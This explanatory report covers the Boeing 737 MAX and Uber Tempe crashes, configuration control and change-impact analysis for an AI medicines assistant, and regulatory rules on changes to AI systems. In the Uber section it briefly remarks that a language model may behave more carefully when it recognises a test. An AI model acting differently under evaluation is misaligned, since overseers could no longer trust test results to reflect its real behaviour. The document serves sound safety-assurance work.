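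Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would trim away the extra force at once, and would follow the memorised emergency procedure for a *runaway stabiliser*, in which the stabiliser keeps moving on its own. That procedure ends with the crew cutting power to the motor. The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with FAA rules and guidance. FAA guidance allowed about four seconds for pilots to recognise the problem and respond, but the international panel found no studies supporting the guidance on reaction times.

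Boeing had some evidence against the assumption that pilots would respond quickly. In a simulator session in 2012, one pilot, helped by a colleague, took about four seconds to deal with an unintended activation during a tight turn. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", because he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. An engineer asked in an email whether Boeing should assume that some pilots would react too slowly and raise the rating accordingly.

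This result came from an extreme manoeuvre that Boeing rated separately, so it does not directly contradict the "major" rating, but it was still a reason to doubt that pilots would respond as assumed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing repeated the ten-second finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but neither Boeing nor the committee found a record that anyone had given it to the FAA. Four of those documents date from the day of the redesign or later, yet their wording on reaction times hardly changed.

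### What Boeing reassessed after the change

Accounts conflict on what Boeing did after March 2016. Gates concluded that Boeing did not re-evaluate the system before certification, and Hampton and Daniels wrote that it did no further simulator testing of the hazards. But according to a footnote in the NTSB report, pilots re-evaluated the preliminary hazard assessments in a motion simulator after the change, and the ratings stayed the same.

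The NTSB had reviewed parts of Boeing's safety analysis, so its account deserves more weight on this point. The accounts are also partly about different analyses. Boeing had completed a separate study of what would happen if several systems failed together before the redesign, and decided that its procedures did not require a new one. Boeing acknowledged in slides it showed the FAA in December 2018, seven weeks after the first crash, that the safety assessment "was not updated to reflect certified design". It maintained that an updated version would have assumed the same crew response and reached the same result.

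The evidence suggests that Boeing checked whether a single, stronger activation was still a "major" hazard, but did not redo the study of combined failures or correct the documents. The NTSB found that none of Boeing's simulator tests had evaluated the combined effect of the cockpit alarms, so the recheck did not cover that either.

Boeing's own engineers raised the missing questions. In December 2015 one of them asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 a test pilot noticed that MCAS was undoing his trim inputs, and an engineer asked what would happen if the sensor reading was wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately, which was false. Another wrote that he did not consider the repeated activations a safety issue, although a pilot fighting them could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

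At a meeting on 22 June, a group decided that no redesign was needed to deal with a false reading. Boeing later told the committee that its technical experts and pilots had expected crews to manage the problem with well-understood techniques. The group considered repeated activations no worse than a single one, but Boeing did not record this judgement in its formal certification papers, so regulators could not question it there. The programme's chief engineer had approved MCAS without knowing that it depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

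### What the regulator was told

FAA engineers told Gates that the safety assessment they had seen gave the limit as 0.6 degrees, and that they learned of the 2.5-degree limit from a bulletin Boeing sent to airlines after the first crash. Boeing says that it told the FAA and foreign regulators about the expanded system many times, and that FAA staff observed it during certification flights.

The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing had not submitted certification documents detailing the change to MCAS, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* reports that key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general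 they did not. The FAA first reviewed MCAS in detail in January 2019, after the first crash.

On the morning that Boeing's leaders approved the stronger version of MCAS, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not determine whether the pilot did.

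Boeing said it made the removal because pilots needed information for flying the aircraft rather than details of its systems. The committee attributes the removal largely to cost. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and minutes from 2013 show that employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and training. In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay a $243.6 million penalty to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA.

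Engineers disagreed about whether an outdated document was acceptable. A former FAA engineer told Gates, "The numbers should match whatever design was tested and fielded." A former Boeing engineer thought the old numbers could remain for a time if reviewers had concluded that the change did not affect the hazard's severity. That rule works for a minor change, but only if the reviewers have the new numbers. In this respect the MAX resembled Mars Polar Lander, whose expert reviewers identified the right hazard but had an inaccurate description of the software.

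### How the crews responded

A false sensor reading activated MCAS on three flights. The aircraft that crashed near Jakarta on 29 October 2018 had shown the same fault on its previous flight, with a different crew. The NTSB compared the three flights using preliminary data from the flight recorders.

| Flight | Error in the sensor | What the crew did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, previous flight | About 20 degrees | Countered several activations, then cut the power to the stabiliser motor and trimmed by hand | Landed safely |
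| Lion Air 610 | About 20 degrees | Countered more than 20 activations, but did not fully counter the last few | Crashed, killing 189 people |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302 | About 59 degrees | Countered two activations, cut the power, then apparently restored it | Crashed, killing 157 people |

None of the crews responded as Boeing had assumed. The stabiliser stopped moving whenever the pilots used their trim switches, so the fault did not look like a runaway stabiliser. Each crew was also dealing with a shaking control column and conflicting airspeed and altitude readings.

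The procedure that Boeing relied on could fail even when pilots attempted it. The Ethiopian pilots cut the power, as the procedure required, but by then the stabiliser was holding the nose down. They needed an average force of about 94 pounds on the control columns to keep the nose up. According to Hampton and Daniels, the aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure made the trim wheel impossible to turn by hand. The pilots appear to have restored the power so that they could use the electric switches, and MCAS then activated for the last time.

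All MAX aircraft were also meant to warn pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed. A supplier's correction to another problem had accidentally made the warning depend on an optional display, and Boeing's testing did not catch this. A working warning might not have saved either flight, but it would have given the crews one more clue.

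### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber was testing its driving software on a public road in a Volvo XC90 to which it had added sensors and computers. One employee sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. This account follows the NTSB's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

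Volvo sells the XC90 with a system that warns of a collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not respond. Uber turned this system off whenever its own software was in control, because it was concerned that the two sets of radar might interfere with each other and because the car had no mechanism for prioritizing conflicting braking commands. Volvo's tests of its emergency braking therefore provided no evidence about how the car would behave under Uber's software.

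Uber's software could brake by itself, but Uber had limited this too. False alarms could make the car brake violently, so the software suppressed braking for one second after it detected an emergency. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though hard braking might have made the impact less severe.

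The operator was therefore the main protection against a hazard that the software handled badly. Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a computer. It then gave both jobs to one person.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Time before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
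| 5.2 seconds | It reclassified her as an unknown object that was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 seconds | It switched between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 seconds | It classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 seconds | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 seconds | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and began the one-second delay |
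| 0.2 seconds | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the steering wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. The software had detected her early enough to stop. But each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk.

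The one-second delay made the crash worse but was probably not decisive by itself. At about 43 miles an hour, a car travels about 23 metres in 1.2 seconds and needs about 26 metres to stop under hard braking. On those figures, braking immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 to roughly 15 miles an hour, which might have saved Herzberg's life. But since the car could no longer have stopped in time, under Uber's rule it would have slowed gradually even without the delay. The software would have had to recognise the danger earlier to avoid the collision.

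Volvo later simulated the crash with its own emergency braking switched on, using 20 variations in how Herzberg might have moved. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the results, and a simulation can't settle what would have happened, but the results support the NTSB's conclusion that Uber had removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it.

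The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking at her phone, which was streaming a television programme, and an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising operators poorly and failing to guard against complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to automation that usually works. Uber could review video of its operators but rarely did, and the NTSB found that removing the second person had made this weak supervision more harmful.

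Uber did not have a formal safety case for the car at the time, and the NTSB found that its self-driving division also lacked a formal safety plan. Uber was relying on the operator without a structured argument that one person could do what the job now required. Unlike the MAX crashes, then, this crash did not expose an error in a written argument. Uber published a framework for a safety case in 2019.

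### Separating the mismatch from other causes

Both companies relied on people to intervene after changing the conditions they would face. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond quickly and correctly. The redesign then made each unintended activation more powerful at low speeds, and leaving MCAS out of the manuals made it harder for pilots to understand what was happening. Uber relied on an operator's attention after removing a colleague who might have noticed a lapse. That attention mattered more because the Volvo system was inactive and Uber's own software had a delay.

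These changes do not fully explain the crashes. If Boeing had made the other changes to MCAS but kept the limit at 0.6 degrees, and every document had been accurate, a faulty sensor could still have caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crews would have had more time to respond, but the design would still have been poor. Boeing later changed the design so that MCAS compares both sensors, activates only once for each high reading and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the column.

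A replacement sensor that workshop staff had probably miscalibrated contributed to the Lion Air crash. Weak oversight contributed to both MAX crashes. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees could approve work on the agency's behalf. For the Tempe crash, the NTSB also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated driving tests and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

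Uber's software also had a design fault that would have made it lose track of Herzberg's path even with two people in the car. A second person might have seen her or told the operator to put down the phone, but that person's job involved looking at a computer part of the time. Uber removed a possible safeguard, but we can't say whether it would have worked.

### What a matched test would have revealed

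If the NTSB footnote is right, Boeing essentially repeated the original simulator test for the MAX with a limit of 2.5 degrees, and the rating did not change. Matching the configuration in this way is the obvious application of "test what you use", but it was not enough because the test still consisted of one movement of the stabiliser without the other effects of a failed sensor.

A more revealing test would have fed a false sensor reading to the complete, final system and let an ordinary crew respond. The stick shaker, the conflicting readings and the repeated activations would all have occurred without anyone having to anticipate each one. It would very probably have shown that repeated activations were worse than a single one and that the fault did not resemble an ordinary runaway stabiliser.

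Such a test might still not have produced a crash. If one crew in five would lose control, five test crews would all succeed about a third of the time, and Boeing would need 14 successes in a row to rule out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence. Test pilots who expect a fault are also likely to recognise it sooner than an airline crew just after take-off. Boeing's engineers would have learned more by measuring how long each crew took and how far out of trim the aircraft became than by counting recoveries.

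The people running such a test also need to be independent of the manufacturer. Before allowing the MAX to fly again, the FAA tested how pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee said Boeing "inappropriately influenced" those tests.

A matched test for Uber would have run the car on a closed track in the same configuration as on the road, with Volvo's braking inactive and the one-second delay in place. If engineers had moved a dummy with a bicycle across the track, well away from any crosswalk, the car would probably have failed much as it did in Tempe. The same car might have passed a test at a marked crosswalk, because the software predicted that people would cross there, so the test had to use the right situation as well as the right configuration to expose the fault.

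Uber would have learned little about the operator from a track test, because an employee who knows that a dummy is about to appear will watch the road. A language model may likewise behave more carefully when it recognises a test. Uber needed to observe its operators on ordinary shifts, after the car had driven for hours without trouble, and it already had the video to do this.

MCAS was conventional software with nothing learned from data. An engineer who had the correct limit could have calculated that two uncorrected activations would take the stabiliser to the end of its travel. Uber's system used trained models to recognise objects, and nobody could have predicted from the code how they would classify a woman pushing a bicycle at night, so that part needed testing. But people had written the rules that delayed braking, discarded her earlier positions and did not account for pedestrians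 away from crosswalks. Reviewers could have identified the danger from those rules before the car went on the road.

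## Keeping evidence tied to a changing system

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX still described an early version of MCAS when the aircraft entered service. *Configuration control* is meant to prevent this kind of mismatch. Engineers record exactly which version of a system is in use, and nobody may change it without approval. Before approving a change, they do a *change-impact analysis* to work out what the change could affect and which evidence it puts in doubt.

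### The procedure

Suppose the hospital buys the output filter for its medicines assistant from a separate supplier and runs it on its own computers, so it can choose when to change versions. The supplier has just released version 5 to replace version 4.

1. The hospital lists everything that can affect an answer: the model snapshot, the system prompt, both filters, the harness, the list of approved doses and the instructions that tell nurses when to check a dose. Software computes a short identifier from the list, such as A41. If the hospital can't inspect a part, such as text that the model's provider adds, it lists that part as unknown.
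2. It attaches the identifier to every test result, with the date, the questions and the scoring method. The report then gives a score for A41 instead of a score for "the medicines assistant".
3. It checks for changes every night. Software compares the running parts with the approved list. To catch changes in the parts it can't inspect, the hospital also repeats 300 fixed questions. If a hidden change alters the verdict on 1 per cent of such questions, the set has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The hospital also has to know how many verdicts vary by chance.
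4. When a part changes, or somebody proposes to change it, the engineers trace which claims in the safety case depend on it.
5. They rerun the tests behind those claims on the new configuration.
6. They approve the change if the results stay within limits that they wrote down beforehand. Otherwise they keep the old version, or *roll back* to it if the new one is already running.

### Which evidence survives a new filter

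The fourth step sorts the hospital's evidence as follows.

| Evidence | Does it depend on the output filter? | Status after the change |
|---|---|---|
| The bare model's knowledge of poisons, tested without filters | No | Still valid |
| A check that the assistant can't alter patient records | No | Still valid |
| Pharmacists' marks for 3,000 answers, given before filtering | No | Still valid for what the model writes, but not for what nurses see |
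| Attempts by a red team to get harmful answers from the whole assistant | Yes | Rerun |
| The share of urgent questions that get an answer | Yes | Rerun |
| Response times | Yes | Rerun |
| Observations of how often nurses check a dose | Indirectly, because blocked answers may change their habits | Review after a few weeks |

Some of the reruns take little compute. This filter acts last and can only pass or block an answer, so the engineers can run the 3,000 stored answers through both versions without using the model again. If version 5 passes nothing that version 4 blocked, then by the rule used for the cart, the probability that a question of this kind produces an answer that version 4 would block and version 5 would pass is below 1 in 1,000, with 95 per cent confidence.

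Version 5 also blocks 12 answers that version 4 passed. The pharmacists review them and find that nine were harmless, including four that explained how to treat a paracetamol overdose. The hospital had decided beforehand that the filter must never block advice on treating an overdose, so it keeps version 4 and sends the four answers to the supplier.

Stored answers can't replace the red team. Its members found their attacks by probing version 4, and an attacker facing version 5 would look for new weaknesses. The stored answers also can't show what a nurse does after the filter blocks her question, such as rephrasing it until it gets through.

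If the hospital had installed version 5 first, it could have rolled back, and the old evidence would have applied again as long as nothing else had changed. This is more complicated for an assistant with a memory, because any notes it stored while version 5 was running would still be there after the rollback.

### Marking suspect evidence automatically

A real safety case may contain hundreds of pieces of evidence, and engineers who trace the dependencies by hand can miss some. In *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, Jaradat and Graydon (2014) proposed using software for part of this tracing. They assume that engineers have drawn the safety argument as a diagram that links each claim to its evidence. Each piece of evidence has a version number and an *input manifest*, which lists the inputs used to produce it and their versions. Claims that refer to a design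 document also include that document's version.

Software can then find places where one argument cites two versions of the same evidence, and evidence whose manifest lists an older version of something than the argument cites elsewhere. When an engineer reports a change, the software can also find every manifest that contains the old version.

For the medicines assistant, the manifest for the red-team results might be {(model, 7), (system prompt, 3), (input filter, 2), (output filter, 4)}. Once the current configuration includes (output filter, 5), the software finds that the manifest has a lower number for the output filter and marks the results as suspect.

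Jaradat and Graydon's example is a system that estimates how much fuel a heavy vehicle has left. The engine powers the steering and brakes, so running out of fuel on the road is dangerous. The software has five threads, tasks that take turns on one processor. Engineers had used a model checker, a program that examines the possible sequences of steps, to show that the threads in the design could not get stuck.

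In the example, an engineer then simplifies the design by moving one thread's work into another. She updates the version number in the part of the argument that describes what the threads do, but doesn't think about whether the threads could now get stuck. The manifest of the earlier analysis still lists the old design, so the software marks that analysis as out of date.

Evidence often depends on other evidence. A life test may establish a component's reliability, a failure modes and effects analysis may use that figure, and a fault tree may use the analysis. If the software also records what each input was based on, it can follow the chain and mark the fault tree when somebody repeats the life test. Tracking versions this way is an old idea, as Jaradat and Graydon acknowledge. Programmers use a tool called `make` to rebuild only the parts of a program whose source files have changed.

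A mark shows only that the evidence is old, and an engineer has to judge whether it still holds. The software also can't mark evidence if the manifest omits the part that changed. If the hospital never listed the provider's hidden prompt, none of the three checks will reveal that the prompt is different. Jaradat and Graydon had not yet built or tried the method when they published it, so they could not say how much work it would save or how many of its marks would be false alarms.

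### Why tracing works poorly for learned parts

A manifest is useful when different claims depend on different parts. That was true of the output filter, so the hospital could keep several of its results. But nearly every claim about the assistant's answers depends on the model's weights, so if the hospital moves from version 7 to version 8, the software will mark almost all the results without showing which are likely to have changed. The engineers can't solve this by listing parts of the network separately, because further training may alter all of them.

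Changing one learned part can also affect how well another works. The filter's supplier may have trained it on version 7's answers. If version 8 words its answers differently, the filter may miss some dangerous ones even though the filter hasn't changed. The manifest for a test of the filter should therefore include the model whose answers the filter checked. The manifest for a test of the model should include the system prompt, which developers often adjust until a particular model follows it. Once the manifests are this complete, changing any learned part puts most of the evidence in doubt.

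Engineers can then use a broad paired test to decide which full tests to repeat. They run both versions of the model on the same questions, which cover every marked claim, and repeat the full tests where the answers differ. If no question covers a claim, the evidence for that claim remains in doubt.

Jaradat and Graydon note that a complete approach would also structure the argument so that a predicted change affects as little of it as possible. The hospital could do this with a conventional program that reads each answer and blocks any dose above the approved maximum. The claim that no nurse sees such a dose would then depend mainly on that program, and most of the evidence for it would remain valid when the model is replaced. The engineers would still have to check that the program recognises doses in the new model's wording, because it might miss a dose if version 8 writes "half a gram"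 where version 7 wrote "500 mg".

### Testing again after integration

A component can also pass its own tests and then behave differently once installed. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a learned component. The method's sixth and last stage covers installation in the complete system, and developers repeat that stage whenever they update the component.

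The developers first log their assumptions about the chip, the sensors, the software libraries and the inputs the component will receive. They then compare the real platform with the log and show that any differences do not compromise the safety requirements. Next, they write a test plan, including the expected results and why the tests are sufficient, and run the tests on the installed component.

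Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a road-sign detector. Its developers trained it with TensorFlow, a common software library, but the car needs a lighter version of the library, which stores the weights at lower precision. Although the chip in the car matches the one in the log, the developers rerun their verification tests on that chip because the conversion may have made the detector worse.

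AMLAS also requires monitoring, because a system can turn out to be hazardous even when nobody has changed it. During the deployment of an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers found a hazard they had not identified at the design stage. The system could correctly detect cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, so they re-evaluated the original hazard analysis. If they had reviewed the safety case only after software updates, they might have missed the problem.

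The method is designed for components that are trained on labelled examples before deployment, so it would need adapting for the medicines assistant. Its developers are still evaluating how well it works in practice.

### What regulators allow manufacturers to change

Regulators have to decide which changes need a new assessment and who makes that judgement. The main rules in four areas are as follows.

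| Area | What triggers reassessment | What may change without it |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (EU) | A "major" change, meaning one with an appreciable effect on airworthiness | Minor changes, which an approved design organisation can approve itself |
| Medical devices (US) | A significant change that no authorised plan covers | Changes described in an authorised plan, if the manufacturer follows it |
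| Road vehicles (UN) | A software update that affects the vehicle's approval | Other updates, once the manufacturer has assessed and recorded them |
| High-risk AI systems (EU) | A "substantial modification" | Changes that the provider planned and the first assessment covered |

The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper in 2024 on machine learning in aircraft. It distinguishes the *trained model* from the *inference model*, which is the version the developer converts to run on the onboard computer. EASA expects the developer to verify both. The guidance covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval, so an airline could not let such a model learn in flight, and a retrained model would count as a design change.

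Medical device manufacturers in the United States can get some changes approved in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally expects a new submission when a manufacturer significantly modifies a device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Manufacturers can instead submit a *predetermined change control plan*, which the FDA reviews along with the device. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer then doesn't need a new submission for each modification in the plan.

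A plan has three parts, which the FDA set out in December 2024 in an earlier version of the guidance. The first describes the specific changes. The second is the protocol for making them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and the release of the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance is not binding, but it describes what the agency expects.

A manufacturer could use such a plan for a sepsis alert that it retrains on each hospital's records. The plan might allow retraining once a quarter, and its protocol might forbid releasing any version that catches less than 60 per cent of cases, either overall or among emergency patients. If the manufacturer wanted to extend the alert to children, it would need a new submission, because the plan doesn't cover them. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes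 a flowchart in the guidance that helps manufacturers decide such questions.

The minimum should be fixed, because small losses can add up from one version to the next or as a system learns in use.

Road vehicles need *type approval*, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before the manufacturer sells it. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers software updates to approved vehicles. An EU act added this regulation to the EU's approval requirements.

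The regulation nearly makes the principle law. Before an update, the manufacturer must consider whether "test results no longer cover the vehicle after modification". It must also record the update's purpose, the functions the update may affect, whether it affects any approved system, and confirmation that it passed verification and validation. If an update is relevant to the approval, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new approval before installing it in cars already on the road, as Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained in a presentation.

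Cars also have an equivalent of the hospital's A41. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle rules, the manufacturer assigns a number to the software relevant to a UN regulation. If the car does not store this number, the manufacturer must declare the software versions to the authority and make them readable through the car's diagnostic port. An inspector can therefore connect to a car and compare its software with the approval, which customers of a hosted language model cannot do.

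The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. A substantial modification is a change made after the system goes on the market that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. If the system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

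These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

The Act's definition has no measurable threshold. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the European Commission has published an indicative threshold for general-purpose models, based on computing power, but that it mainly concerns fine-tuning. Replacing a filter or a system prompt takes almost no computing power, even if it greatly changes the answers.

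The FDA's plans seem best suited to learned systems, because the manufacturer commits to tests and limits before it has an update that it wants to sell. The UN regulation requires a judgement about each update, and a manufacturer that has retrained a network can't tell from the design whether the old tests still cover it. But a plan can include only the changes that somebody predicted, and its value depends on the quality of its tests.

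### Identifiers and change notices for hosted models

The hospital can control its own output filter but not the model that another company runs for it. The two audits described earlier found that no provider published a complete chain of custody between its tests and its service. Abraham and Bucknall propose that a provider's duties depend on the kind of change it makes.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider would have to do |
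|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in the answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A new system prompt, filter, routing policy, tool or similar part | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

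If the provider replaced its input filter, the component trigger would require it to tell the hospital. If the new filter also changed refusals sharply, even for the better, the capability trigger would require new tests. For example, the unannounced fall in compliance with harmful requests in the June case study of a Google model would very probably have set off the capability trigger.

The proposal's thresholds are only illustrations. Abraham and Bucknall warn that a provider could keep its answers to the fixed questions stable while its system changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the questions or giving qualified outsiders non-public questions. They also want legal protection for people who test these services in good faith, since many providers' terms restrict such tests.

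The hospital needs time to run its own tests before a change, so a notice that arrives afterwards is of limited use. Advance notice and the right to stay on the old version for a while would help more, though the provider will eventually retire that version. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's cloud service listed it until 10 September. A customer could have gained 143 days by moving to Amazon, but would then have been using a different configuration from the one it had tested.

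More informative identifiers are already feasible. An evaluator can record the content-based identifier that the host Replicate gives a deployment and later use it to request the same version. Together AI was the only one of seven hosts in the audit to publish the numerical precision of the models it serves. But none of the seven developers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version its chatbot was using.

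### What a weight fingerprint cannot show

An identifier of this kind usually relies on a *hash*, a short code computed from a file. A common method, SHA-256, produces a 256-bit code, and changing one bit of the file changes about half of the code's bits. People can safely treat two files with the same code as identical, so a hash of a model's weights works very well for checking a downloaded file.

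A weight hash does not cover the rest of the configuration, though. If a hidden prompt caused the gap between the two routes in the June case study, a hash would not have revealed the prompt.

A different hash shows that the files differ, but not by how much or whether the difference matters. In Liu and Tsai's experiments, some differences had no effect and others changed the model's answers.

A customer can't compute the hash of weights on somebody else's computer, so the provider could report the correct hash and answer with a cheaper model. *Attestation* is meant to prevent this. A chip with a protected area measures the software it loads and signs the measurement with a key the chip's manufacturer can vouch for. The customer sends a random number, which the chip includes in what it signs, so the provider can't reuse an old signed measurement.

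The June case study proposes two levels of proof. An honest provider could return a signed field with every answer, naming the service and configuration that produced it. This would take little effort and would resolve most accidental mismatches. Customers would need hardware attestation to guard against dishonest providers. Existing systems can attest to the software that serves the model, but they don't normally cover the system prompt and filters, so the study suggests adding a hash of these to a signed receipt for each answer.

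Such a receipt would help the hospital only if the developer published the matching code with its safety results. Otherwise, the hospital would know which configuration had answered the nurse but not how that configuration had performed in tests. The receipt would also leave out anything that ran outside the protected area, such as a filter on another machine that altered the answer.

### Security fixes that cannot wait

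Strict control of changes can be dangerous. If attackers are already exploiting a hole in the assistant's software, the hospital may run a greater risk by waiting for tests than by installing an untested fix. In *Towards Continuous Safety Assessment in Context of DevOps*, Zeller (2021) describes this conflict in industry, where safety-critical systems must be recertified after each change but manufacturers need to deliver security patches quickly.

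Zeller, who works at Siemens, proposes automating much of the safety assessment. Each component would have its own small fault tree, and software would combine them into a fault tree for the whole system. When an engineer changed the design, the software would rebuild the tree, generate tests from it, run them and link the results to the safety case. People would still do the first hazard assessment, and independent assessors would still review the result.

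The proposal is an outline, and Zeller reports no trial of it. It derives software fault trees from formal descriptions of what each component does. A neural network has no such description, so the hospital could automate its tests of the medicines assistant more easily than the analysis used to choose them.

The hospital can save time by agreeing on the tests in advance. If a patch affects only the web server, the engineers can run their stored questions through the old and new configurations, compare the results with limits they have already set, and install the patch the same day. They don't need to repeat the pharmacists' marking or the tests of the bare model. This applies the reasoning in the FDA's plans over hours instead of months.

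Another option is a *staged release*, in which an update goes to a few users first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose staff ask 10,000 questions a day and an update makes the assistant fail on 1 in 1,000. A full release would cause about ten failures on the first day, while a release to one ward whose staff ask 200 questions a day would cause about one every five days.

However, the small release also provides less evidence. It has only an 18 per cent chance of producing a failure on the first day, so the hospital might easily conclude that the update was safe. Staged release works best against faults that appear quickly and often, and is much less useful against rare errors. It would very probably have limited the damage from the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. It also leaves most users with the security hole during the rollout.

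If a fix is urgent, the hospital can install the patch after a short test and temporarily limit what the assistant is used for. It might turn off answers about doses until the engineers finish the remaining tests, while still letting nurses look up side effects. The safety case then makes fewer claims for a few days, but the hospital does not have to assume that the old evidence covers the new configuration.

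Fixes that involve retraining are harder to handle this way. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example retrains its models every day to block new jailbreaks, and nobody could repeat a full set of safety tests that often. The developer could instead run a short test each day on both harmful and harmless requests, and the full set once a week. The short test should compare each day's model with the last fully tested model, not the previous day's.
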